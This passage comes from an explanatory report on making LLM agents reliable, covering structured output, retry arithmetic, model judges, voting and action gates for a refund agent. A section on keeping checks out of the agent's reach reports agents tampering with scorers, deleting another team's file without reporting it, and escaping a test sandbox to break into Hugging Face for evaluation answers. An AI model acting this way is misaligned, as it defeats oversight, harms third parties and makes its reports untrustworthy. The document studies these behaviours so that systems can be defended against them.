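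Complicated formats are harder to enforce. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained output as a service, and *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the three services on 210 extractions from documents. Each service supported only part of the standard language for describing JSON formats and rejected some descriptions. For company financial filings, which used a form with 369 fields, none of the outputs was valid. Even when a service returned valid JSON, the extracted values could be less accurate than when the prompt only described the format.

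Speed is no longer a strong objection to constrained decoding. On recent serving software, Verma measured a slowdown by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, or 5% to 21% fewer tokens per second. Engineers used to expect constrained decoding to halve a server's output, because the software must work out the legal tokens at every step.

### Strict formats and reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether strict output formats make models reason worse and, if so, whether the cause is the constraint or the request for the format. Verma tested the two separately on 200 school mathematics problems. Three models answered in free text, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, and then with software that enforced JSON.

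| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON did little harm and helped two of the models. Enforcing it barely affected Qwen3-8B but lowered Llama's score by 25 points. Limits on output length can easily distort such comparisons. In an early version of this test, Qwen3-8B scored only 27% in free text because its long reasoning hit the limit before it reached an answer.

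*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) instead attributes most of the harm from structured output to the prompt. Every open-weight model tested reasoned and wrote worse when the prompt asked for a structured format, and enforcing the format added little further harm. Recent closed models were largely unaffected. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the harm to the prompt. They tested eleven open-weight models with matched prompts and formats, and constrained decoding did at least as well as ordinary decoding.

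Much of the conflict may depend on whether the model can write out its reasoning before it has to fill in the form. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on hard mathematics problems under several kinds of constraint. When the software forced the model to answer with a function call, it wrote the call without any reasoning and got 10% of the problems right. It got 34% right when the prompt described a long JSON format but didn't restrict what the model could write.

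Several remedies let the model reason before it has to follow a required format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models answer freely and then reformat the answer, or by turning on extended thinking. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that lets the model reason in ordinary text until it produces a trigger token. The software then constrains only the final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

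A constraint on the answer alone can even improve accuracy if it contains information about the task. In one test, a model had to join the last letters of four names, so the software allowed only answers of exactly four letters. With the reasoning held fixed, the smallest model's score rose from 60.7% to 66.1%. Constraining the reasoning was riskier. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

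None of this explains Llama's 25-point loss, since Verma compared a requested format with an enforced one. The result may be specific to that model, grammar or serving software. Most of these tests used small models, and few used forms as complicated as those real businesses use. The shop should let its model reason before filling in a form, then test it on the shop's own complaints with and without the constraint.

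### Valid forms with false values

A grammar restricts which strings a model can produce but can't check them against the facts they describe. Constrained decoding made all of Qwen3-8B's tool calls valid, but it raised the share that named the right function with the right values only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the gain came from calls that were already right in substance but badly formed. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always wrote valid calls and got about 55% of them right, with or without the constraint.

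*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, calls the dangerous case "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema is the description of the required form. A false answer in the required form passes to the next step as if it were true, while a badly formed answer stops the program and gets noticed.

An insurance workflow in the paper by Trooskens and colleagues shows how such an error can affect a payment decision. A model reads a patient's notes and fills in four fields, such as whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. Code then decides whether the insurer should pay for a drug, and approves every patient with that diagnosis. It sends a case to a person if the blood sugar reading is implausible, but it has no such test for the diagnosis. If the model misreads "no history of diabetes" and enters "true", the code, working as designed, approves the claim.

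A designer can rule out some false outputs by restricting the form an output can take. The shop could allow only order numbers that belong to the customer, and only amounts up to the price paid. The model could still pick the wrong order, but it couldn't invent one.

Required fields can cause a model to output false information. If a form requires a delivery date and the customer never gave one, a model constrained to fill it in has to invent one. The form therefore needs a permitted way to mark information as missing, like the statuses in Song's contract. Tool calls likewise need an option to make no call. When no available tool suited the request, Mistral-7B correctly made no call in only 46% of cases, compared with 91.5% for Qwen3-8B. A grammar that always requires a call would reduce both figures to zero.

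### Stronger models and the case against fixed workflows

A fixed workflow contains only the sequences of steps that its author thought of. If models keep getting better at finding their own, the workflow may eventually limit them. Guo and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, tasks that the harness once handled.

Software repair has already moved some way toward less structure. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* describes an earlier system, Agentless, whose fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair worked better than letting an agent plan. More recently, *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that an agent with a deliberately minimal harness solved about 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This shows that a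 strong model can solve most of these problems with very little structure, but the two results come from different models, so they do not show that removing structure caused the improvement.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the time horizons of models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. An agent that can finish longer tasks on its own has less need for a developer to list the steps.

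A time horizon describes tasks that the model fails half the time, which is too often for an agent that issues refunds. Progress is also uneven. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Nor does a time horizon show whether the same model could complete longer tasks inside a fixed workflow.

Few studies directly compare fixed programs with free agents, and most of those used models that newer ones have since surpassed. In the travel-planning test, Qiu and colleagues found that the fixed program's lead over the best rival depended heavily on the model. The lead was 18.5 points with GPT-5.2 and 17.6 with Claude Sonnet 4, but only 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which ATLAS did much better. They had no ATLAS result for GPT-5.2, so the lead there is over a weaker rival. The narrow lead on Gemini fits the idea that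 structure matters less when a free agent is good at the task, although three models are too few to establish a trend. In simulated science experiments, the fixed program helped with familiar procedures, but neither it nor the free agent could solve tasks that required discovery.

A harness may also prevent a model from solving problems it could solve under another. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model on the same software problems under five human-designed harnesses. The model solved 147 problems under the best harness, 184 under at least one, and only 52 under all five. Some of this variation is probably luck, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that even identical runs solve different problems. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a team's first workflow is the best one.

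A more elaborate harness does not necessarily give more control over a model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses on one well-specified software task. The two small harnesses cost 5 to 28 times less to run than the five widely used general-purpose ones, and failed less often. The paper recommends a small harness under the team's own control for jobs that repeat many times a day, and a general assistant for exploratory work.

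Critics and supporters of fixed workflows agree on how to handle fully standardised and open-ended tasks. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) criticises fixed workflows, but accepts them for standardised tasks whose possible paths developers can list completely. Qi, Qiu, Trooskens and their colleagues favour fixed workflows, but all leave open-ended tasks to free agents. The two sides still disagree about the many mostly routine tasks in between, where better models are likely to strengthen the case for giving agents more freedom.

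Better models will reduce the need for fixed structure more in some parts of a workflow than in others. Some structure makes up for a model's weaknesses, such as dividing a job into small prompts because the model loses track of a long one. A better model can make that unnecessary. Other structure enforces a rule, such as checking for earlier refunds before every payment. A better model might skip that check less often, but running it in code would still be safer.

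Whenever developers change the model, they can find out which parts of a workflow are still needed by removing them and testing again. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) suggests reporting an agent's results at several levels of structure, from an open instruction to a fully scripted pipeline. The shop could use this approach to find the least structure its agent needs to handle complaints well, keeping the lookup of earlier refunds in code at every level.

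## Checking outputs, retrying and voting

A grammar can guarantee that code can read the agent's decision, but not that the decision is right. A system can test each decision and ask the model again when the test fails. It can also ask the same question several times and use the answer that wins a vote. Retrying can fix only the mistakes that the test detects, and voting works only if the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next.

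### The arithmetic of check and retry

Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision with probability p on each attempt. The acceptance check accepts a right decision with probability a and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt then yields an accepted right decision with probability pa and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Among the decisions that pass, the share that are right is

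pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

If a check accepts 95% of right decisions and 10% of wrong ones, and the agent is right 70% of the time, then the share of accepted decisions that are right is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.030), or about 96%. If the agent is right only 30% of the time, the same check gives 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.070), or about 80%. The shop therefore can't tell from a check's error rates alone how far to trust a decision that passes.

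The formula is simpler as odds. The odds that a decision is right are p/(1 − p) before the check, and passing the check multiplies them by a/f, which is 9.5 here. Most of the benefit comes from a low f. With p at 0.7, cutting f from 0.10 to 0.01 raises the share of accepted decisions that are right to 99.6%. Raising a from 0.95 to 1 leaves that share at 96% and only avoids some wasted attempts.

Retrying doesn't change this share if the attempts are independent. Let A = pa + (1 − p)f be the probability that the check accepts an attempt. The system reaches attempt j only if the check has rejected all the earlier ones, which happens with probability (1 − A)^(j−1). Attempt j therefore adds (1 − A)^(j−1) × pa to the accepted right decisions and (1 − A)^(j−1) × (1 − p)f to the accepted wrong ones. The extra factor is the same in both, so every attempt adds right and wrong decisions in the same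 proportion. For 1,000 complaints, the expected results are:

| Agent is right | Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 665 | 30 | 305 |
| 70% | 3 | 930 | 42 | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 285 | 70 | 645 |
| 30% | 3 | 587 | 144 | 268 |

With three attempts the shop settles many more complaints, but it also makes more wrong decisions, because more of everything gets through.

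Real attempts are seldom independent, and retrying can then give worse results than this. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested nearly always solved some problems and nearly never solved others. Suppose the refund agent is always right on 700 easy complaints and always wrong on 300 hard ones. With one attempt at each, the check accepts 665 right decisions and 30 wrong ones, as before. With up to three attempts, if the check's errors are independent, it accepts about 700 right decisions and 81 wrong ones, so more than 10% of the accepted decisions are wrong. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually accept all 300 wrong decisions. This is a good reason to set a fixed limit, such as the three attempts in O'Neill's parser design, after which the system abstains or escalates.

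Many systems also tell the model why it failed. In O'Neill's design, each new attempt starts from a cleared conversation, but the model receives the failed parser and the error message. This deliberately makes the attempts dependent, and a specific error message can raise p considerably. It can also raise f, since a model that sees why the check rejected one wrong answer may produce another that passes.

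### What a passing result establishes

Checkers differ in how much a pass proves.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | A bad result that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated property holds in every case the theorem covers | A program with a proved property that its users don't need |
| Tests | The program behaved correctly in the cases tried | A program that fails on an untried input |
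| Schema check | The output has the required fields and types | A $400 refund for a $40 kettle |
| Model judge | A second model found no fault | A plausible falsehood that also misleads the judge |

This order ranks the checkers by how certain their verdicts are, not by how many errors they catch. A schema check is always correct about form, but it accepts almost any well-formed decision about a kettle, so even a mediocre judge would catch more wrong decisions.

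With a proof checker, f is practically zero. The formula then gives 100% for any p above zero, so a poor generator wastes computing time but does no harm. If only one proof in 100 were valid, and the checker accepted every valid one, the system would need about 100 attempts on average. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which ruled them out for most software. Claude might write a different proof on every run, but users of the libraries need only one valid proof of each property.

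According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For each entry point, the proof shows that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, making a memory error or violating an assertion (a condition that programmers write into the code and expect always to hold). This is less than the phrase "verified software" might suggest, but no test could establish it by trying inputs one at a time, since there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different inputs of just 16 bytes.

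The proofs don't establish that a library works correctly. An image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file could have the same property, because it would never crash. The proofs also don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that these entry points never reach. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a real computer could differ from the model.

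Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this limit now matters more than the difficulty of writing proofs. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model translate one of the company's software kits into formal mathematics, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding bugs doesn't show whether the code is correct. Somebody still has to decide what "correct" means for that code and which assumptions are safe. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the black-rectangle example supports it.

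Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of or a program generated. In METR's review, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' code changes that passed the tests. If the maintainers' judgement is the standard, the share of accepted results that were wrong was much larger than in either refund example.

A system can combine checkers, starting with those that are exact and take the least compute. Afoud and Wu (2026) tried this in *VReAct* with a small model on questions that take four linked lookups. One question asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent for England. Without checks, the agent reached a step or token limit in every run and never answered. With checks but no separate planning stage, it answered eight times out of ten and abstained twice. Ordinary code made eight of the study's nine corrections, and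 a model judge made the other.

These results come from only 47 runs on five questions. Afoud and Wu added the checks together with controls on the loop, such as a rule about repeating an action, so their separate effects are unknown. They also warn that a check in code misses any error that its condition does not cover. One of their checks tests whether the answer appears anywhere in the text that the tools returned. The right answer to the question above is Sebastian Cabot, but this check would also accept the name of his father, John, if a search had returned it.

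### How often model judges are wrong

Ordinary code can't test whether an apology is tactful, so developers often use a second model to judge the first one's output. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on pairs of answers to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair was right and the other contained a subtle mistake. GPT-4o picked the right answer in about 57% of pairs, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The reasoning model o1-preview did so in about 75%.

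Judges do better with a detailed list of things to look for. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test in which agents try to reproduce the results of research papers, splits each paper into many small requirements. Its best judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

If the shop's judge accepted 75% of right decisions and 25% of wrong ones, it would raise the share of right decisions from 70% to 87.5%. That may be good enough for choosing between draft apologies, but it would be a poor basis for paying refunds. The judges in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much better. But the models they have to judge have also improved, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

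Some of the errors judges make have little to do with difficulty. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges comparing an answer with a reference solution would often accept a lone colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Ordinary code can catch an empty answer, which is another reason to run it before the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

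The shop therefore needs to know f for its own agent's mistakes, because a figure from somebody else's benchmark may be far off. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong decisions in general but 50% of this agent's wrong decisions, because the two models misread complaints in the same way. If p is 0.7 and a is 0.95, the share of accepted decisions that are right falls from 96% to 82%.

The problem should be worst when a model judges its own work. O'Neill cites research in which models without outside evidence often changed right answers to wrong ones.

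An employee can estimate a and f by grading a sample of decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. In a sample of 200, an agent that is right 70% of the time makes about 60 wrong decisions. If the judge accepted six of these, the best estimate of f would be 10%, but values from about 4% to 20% would also fit the result. The share of accepted decisions that are right could then be from about 92% to 98%.

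### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

All these calculations assume that the agent cannot change the check. If a coding agent weakens a test so that a wrong program passes, f is 1 for that attempt, however good the original test was.

Agents do cheat in ways like this, some models far more than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using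 and didn't report it.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

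Even a low rate of tampering matters when a process relies on its check. If the agent that is right 70% of the time tampers with the check and gets a wrong result accepted in 4% of runs, the share of accepted results that are wrong rises from 4.3% to 9.7%. The tampering adds more wrong results than the check's own errors do. Gray Swan's figures include other kinds of cheating and come from scenarios chosen to reveal it, so they do not show how often a given agent would tamper in ordinary work. The shop does not need to know this rate if it makes tampering impossible.

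The check should therefore run in a separate program with its own copy of the tests, and the agent should not have permission to write to either. Afoud and Wu add that the verdict must be binding. The agent can ignore a rejection that is only advice. Proof checkers need the same protection, because an agent that can edit the theorem can replace it with an easier one and prove that.

Protected tests can still leak information through their results. An agent that sees which tests failed and can retry many times can write a program that gives the expected answers for those cases but fails on other inputs. Developers can reduce this risk by holding back some tests and running them only once, at the end.

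### A million steps without an error

When no check is available but the model is usually right, asking it several times and comparing the answers can remove most of its errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes this method to an extreme.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a stack of D disks to another peg takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier researchers had asked reasoning models to write out every move. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

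In MAKER, each call produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a known strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model must move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it must make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model returns the move and the resulting position, which goes into the next call. Each call contains only the information needed for that move, so the model never has to process a history of half a million moves.

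For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. In the worst case, all wrong answers are identical. Consider a series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote gives an equally long series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. This holds for every such series, so the odds of the right answer winning are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. Its probability of winning is

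1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The probability of getting all s moves right is this number raised to the power s. If the model gets 99% of single moves right, then for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
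| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

As long as the assumptions hold, voting on small steps scales well. Each extra vote of lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, while the number of calls grows only in proportion to the lead. Going from a lead of three to four takes about a third more calls and raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. A task 99 times as long would need only one more vote of lead.

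Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, after estimating each candidate's error rate and price on a sample of moves. Some reasoning models were no more accurate on single moves, and all the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. With short answers, gpt-4.1-mini made roughly one error in 1,000 moves, so a lead of three votes was enough. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

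The run needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million answers. The shortest answer in the first round had 256 tokens, so the model generated at least about 800 million tokens. At OpenAI's 2025 list price of $1.60 per million output tokens, those would cost about $1,300, not counting the prompts.

A few lines of ordinary code would solve the same puzzle for free. Meyerson and colleagues concede this, and say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long plan, not whether it can find one. They supplied the strategy themselves. In a preliminary experiment, models also voted on how to split up a task. The system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was tested on and 95% of the six-digit pairs. Most business tasks don't divide into such uniform steps, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for them.

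### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER discards an answer before the vote if it exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. In one discarded answer, the model treated a disk as movable although a smaller one lay on top of it. It counted three legal moves, although under the instructions there should have been only one, then repeated the same reasoning until it hit the limit of 2,048 tokens.

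Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It helped more by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, since shared mistakes like these can make the result of the vote wrong.

Developers more often try to repair a badly formatted answer than discard it. Meyerson and colleagues first used a program that repaired common format errors, but it left more moves with two wrong votes than discarding did. Constrained decoding could have a similar drawback in a voting system, because it prevents the format errors that can signal a model's confusion. Discarding a doubtful answer makes sense when generating another costs a fraction of a cent.

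### Mistakes that repeat

The formula assumes that each vote is an independent draw with the same p. If a question is harder than average, voting can lower the chance of getting it right. For example, if the model gets one move right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and 16% with a lead of four. If a run of a million moves included one such move, the whole run's chance of success could be no higher than that.

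A milder case occurred in MAKER at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In sample answers for both losing candidates, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end and made the same illegal move. The two candidates differed only in where they wrote the moved disk in the new position. MAKER counts answers as equal only if they match exactly, so the votes for this mistake were split between the two candidates, which probably helped the right answer win.

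Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. At one error in 1,000 moves, independent errors would coincide on an average of only about 0.01 moves in a test of this size, so the test could have missed considerable correlation between errors, which the full run then revealed.

Software engineers learned about this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having several teams write the same critical program independently and taking a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, all from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million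 random test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two of these cases, eight programs failed at once. The students had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places. The experiment showed that a calculation that assumes independence can badly overstate the benefit of voting, though a vote could still outperform a typical single program.

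Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models choosing wrong answers at random would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, shared more errors. More accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies.

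Using a different company's model for some of the votes, or as the judge, should therefore help less than the formulas suggest, and may help even less as models improve. Meyerson and colleagues also propose rewording the prompt between votes, so that one awkward phrase can't mislead every answer. Rewording can't help if the information itself is misleading. If 2% of customers describe their complaint in a way that makes every model reach the same wrong conclusion, more votes won't bring the error rate below 2%.

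### Answers that can match

Voting requires answers that match, and long answers rarely do. If each move is right with probability p, a call that covers m moves gets them all right with probability p^m. At p = 0.99, that is 90% for ten moves, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that covering m moves per call instead of one multiplies the expected cost of the whole task by 1/p^(m−1), which at the same p is 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000.

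Those figures apply to a puzzle with only one right move at each step. Voting on open-ended text is harder still, because right answers also differ from each other. Two good apologies will almost never match word for word, so a strict vote might never end. Another model could group drafts that mean the same, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but then that model's errors affect the vote. Programs offer a better option, since a system can run each one on the same inputs and vote on the outputs instead of the code.

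The shop can likewise vote on the part of its task that has a short answer. It could ask the model several times whether the complaint describes damage, allowing only "yes", "no" or "unclear". If the model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, requiring a lead of two votes raises this to 98.8%. The shop needs only one acceptable apology, so it can check a single draft for the right amount and unwanted promises, and ask for another if the draft fails.

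## Limiting which actions the system can take

Checks and votes can still miss a wrong decision, and an agent with a refund tool can then act on it. An action gate is software outside the model that inspects each tool call before it runs and enforces limits on what the agent may do. For example, it can block a refund above the price paid.

### The reference monitor

Operating systems have had such gates for decades. By the early 1970s, people with different security clearances were sharing computers, and the US Air Force wanted to keep them out of each other's files. A 1972 study by a panel under James P. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that every program must go through to reach a file or other resource. The monitor compares each request with a list of permissions and refuses any that the list doesn't allow.

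For this to work, all requests for the resource must go through the monitor. The programs the monitor controls must not be able to change it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

In the shop, only the gate should hold the password for the payment company. If the agent's program also holds it, that program could bypass the gate and exceed the refund limit. The agent must also be unable to edit the policy or the record of past refunds. Because the gate must be small, a few dozen lines of ordinary code suit it better than a second language model, which nobody can test on every possible input. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the same design to agents, but puts the monitor where the agent requests a tool instead of in the core of the operating system.

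### From a proposed call to a verdict

Suppose the agent proposes a $400 refund for the $40 kettle. The application passes the proposed call to the gate, along with facts from sources other than the model, such as which customer wrote and how much the shop has already refunded that day. The gate looks up the order, compares the call with the policy and returns a verdict. It can allow the call, change it (for example, by lowering the refund to $40), block it, or escalate it to an employee. It then logs the verdict and, if the payment goes through, updates the day's total.

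The model receives the result as text and can propose a corrected call. Receiving the result matters most when the gate has changed the call. If the gate changes a $400 payment and the model doesn't receive the result, it will tell the customer that it paid $400.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) sketches a gate with seven checks, including the user's role, the data involved and the remaining budget. The gate allows a call only if all seven pass. If any check fails, the gate requires approval where the policy provides for it, and otherwise denies the call and reports which check failed.

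Developers can write such conditions directly into a program, but many use a policy language so that people who didn't write the agent can read and change the rules. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, lists Rego, Cedar and CEL as common choices. Amazon's Cedar has a formally verified procedure for evaluating rules, which ensures that the software applies each rule as written but not that the rule is correct.

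### Kinds of limit

Limits differ in how much the gate must know to enforce them.

| Limit | Example for the shop | What the gate must know |
|---|---|---|
| Available tools | The agent has no tool for changing prices | The tool's name |
| Permitted values | Refunds go only to the card that paid | The values in the call |
| Cap per action | No refund above the price paid | The amount and the order record |
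| Total or rate | At most $3,000 in refunds in any 24 hours | A running total |
| Order of steps | No refund before a lookup of earlier refunds | What the agent has done so far |
| Data flow | No customer's data in a reply to another | Where each piece of data came from |
| Sandbox | The agent's program can contact only two servers | Nothing about the call |

Withholding a tool is the simplest limit and one of the strongest. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team of agents that handles a company's bills and runs on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Each agent and each tool has its own compartment, and they can communicate only through channels declared in a policy file. The coordinating agent can check the bank's status and add a payee, but it has no channel to the function that makes payments, so it has to delegate payments to other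 agents.

A single task may need several kinds of limit. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy language for agents, using the example of an agent that must send Alice a public version of a confidential report. The rules require the address to come from a particular directory and the text to come from the program that removes the confidential parts, and they allow only one message. The application sets these rules before the task begins, and the agent can only propose calls.

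### What a refund cap guarantees

If the shop delivered $900,000 of goods in the last 30 days, a faulty or manipulated agent could refund nearly all of it without breaking the existing limits on price and time. A cap on the total gives a much lower bound:

L ≤ C × D

The shop can lose at most the gate's cap on refunds in any 24 hours, multiplied by the number of days, rounded up, before somebody stops the agent. If the cap is $3,000 and somebody stops the agent within three days, improper refunds can total at most $9,000, whatever the model writes. This limit holds even if every refund is improper, so nobody has to estimate how often the model makes mistakes.

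Under the formula, halving the time to detection lowers the bound as much as halving the cap, without turning away any valid claims. A daily review of refunds may therefore be a better choice than a very low cap. A separate limit of $200 per refund doesn't change the bound, but it means an agent would need at least 15 refunds to use up a day's allowance, which gives the shop more chances to notice.

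The bound depends on details of the gate's code. If the total resets at midnight instead of covering the last 24 hours, a fault that runs for 72 hours from noon on Monday spans four calendar days, and the bound rises to $12,000. If two requests arrive together and the gate reads the old total for both, it may approve both when the limit allows only one. To prevent this, the gate must reserve the amount before it sends the payment.

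The cap covers only money that leaves through the refund tool, not what the agent promises. If the agent writes "We'll send a new kettle and $500 for your trouble", the gate lets the message through because the agent is allowed to use the reply tool. The shop could check replies for such promises or have ordinary code write the sentence about the refund. The cap also doesn't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, so a morning of undeserved refunds can use it up and leave customers with valid claims waiting until the next day.

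### Rules about the order of steps

A rule such as "no refund before approval" depends on what happened earlier in the run. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a gate that enforces such rules. One of their examples requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, the rule could be written as

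(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

The symbol ¬ means "no", U means "until", ∧ means "and", and G means "at every step". Software turns the formula into a small state machine that updates as the agent acts. The machine for this formula stores only whether approval has happened, however long the run is.

| Proposed call | Approved so far? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | No | Block, and tell the agent to get approval first |
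| Request approval, which succeeds | No | Allow, and record the approval |
| Refund $50 | Yes | Block, because the amount exceeds $42 |
| Refund $40 | Yes | Allow |

ContrAgent leaves blocked calls out of its record of the run because they never ran. It can also redirect a call to a safer tool or escalate it.

A gate can block actions but can't force the agent to take them. If the shop requires a confirmation message after every refund, no single call breaks the rule, since the agent could always send the message later. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any required actions it hasn't taken and records a failure if the agent still doesn't take them.

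Xiao and colleagues tested the gate on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven settings, such as a bank and a hotel. Each setting has written procedures that permit some requests and forbid others. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks per setting under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
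| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model blocked most forbidden tasks, but they also stopped much legitimate work. Prompting got worse as the number of rules grew, and with ten or more rules the agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks. With a smaller version of the same model, prompting blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Most of the legitimate work lost under ContrAgent was in healthcare, where the agent received an explanation of the block and could have tried again but didn't.

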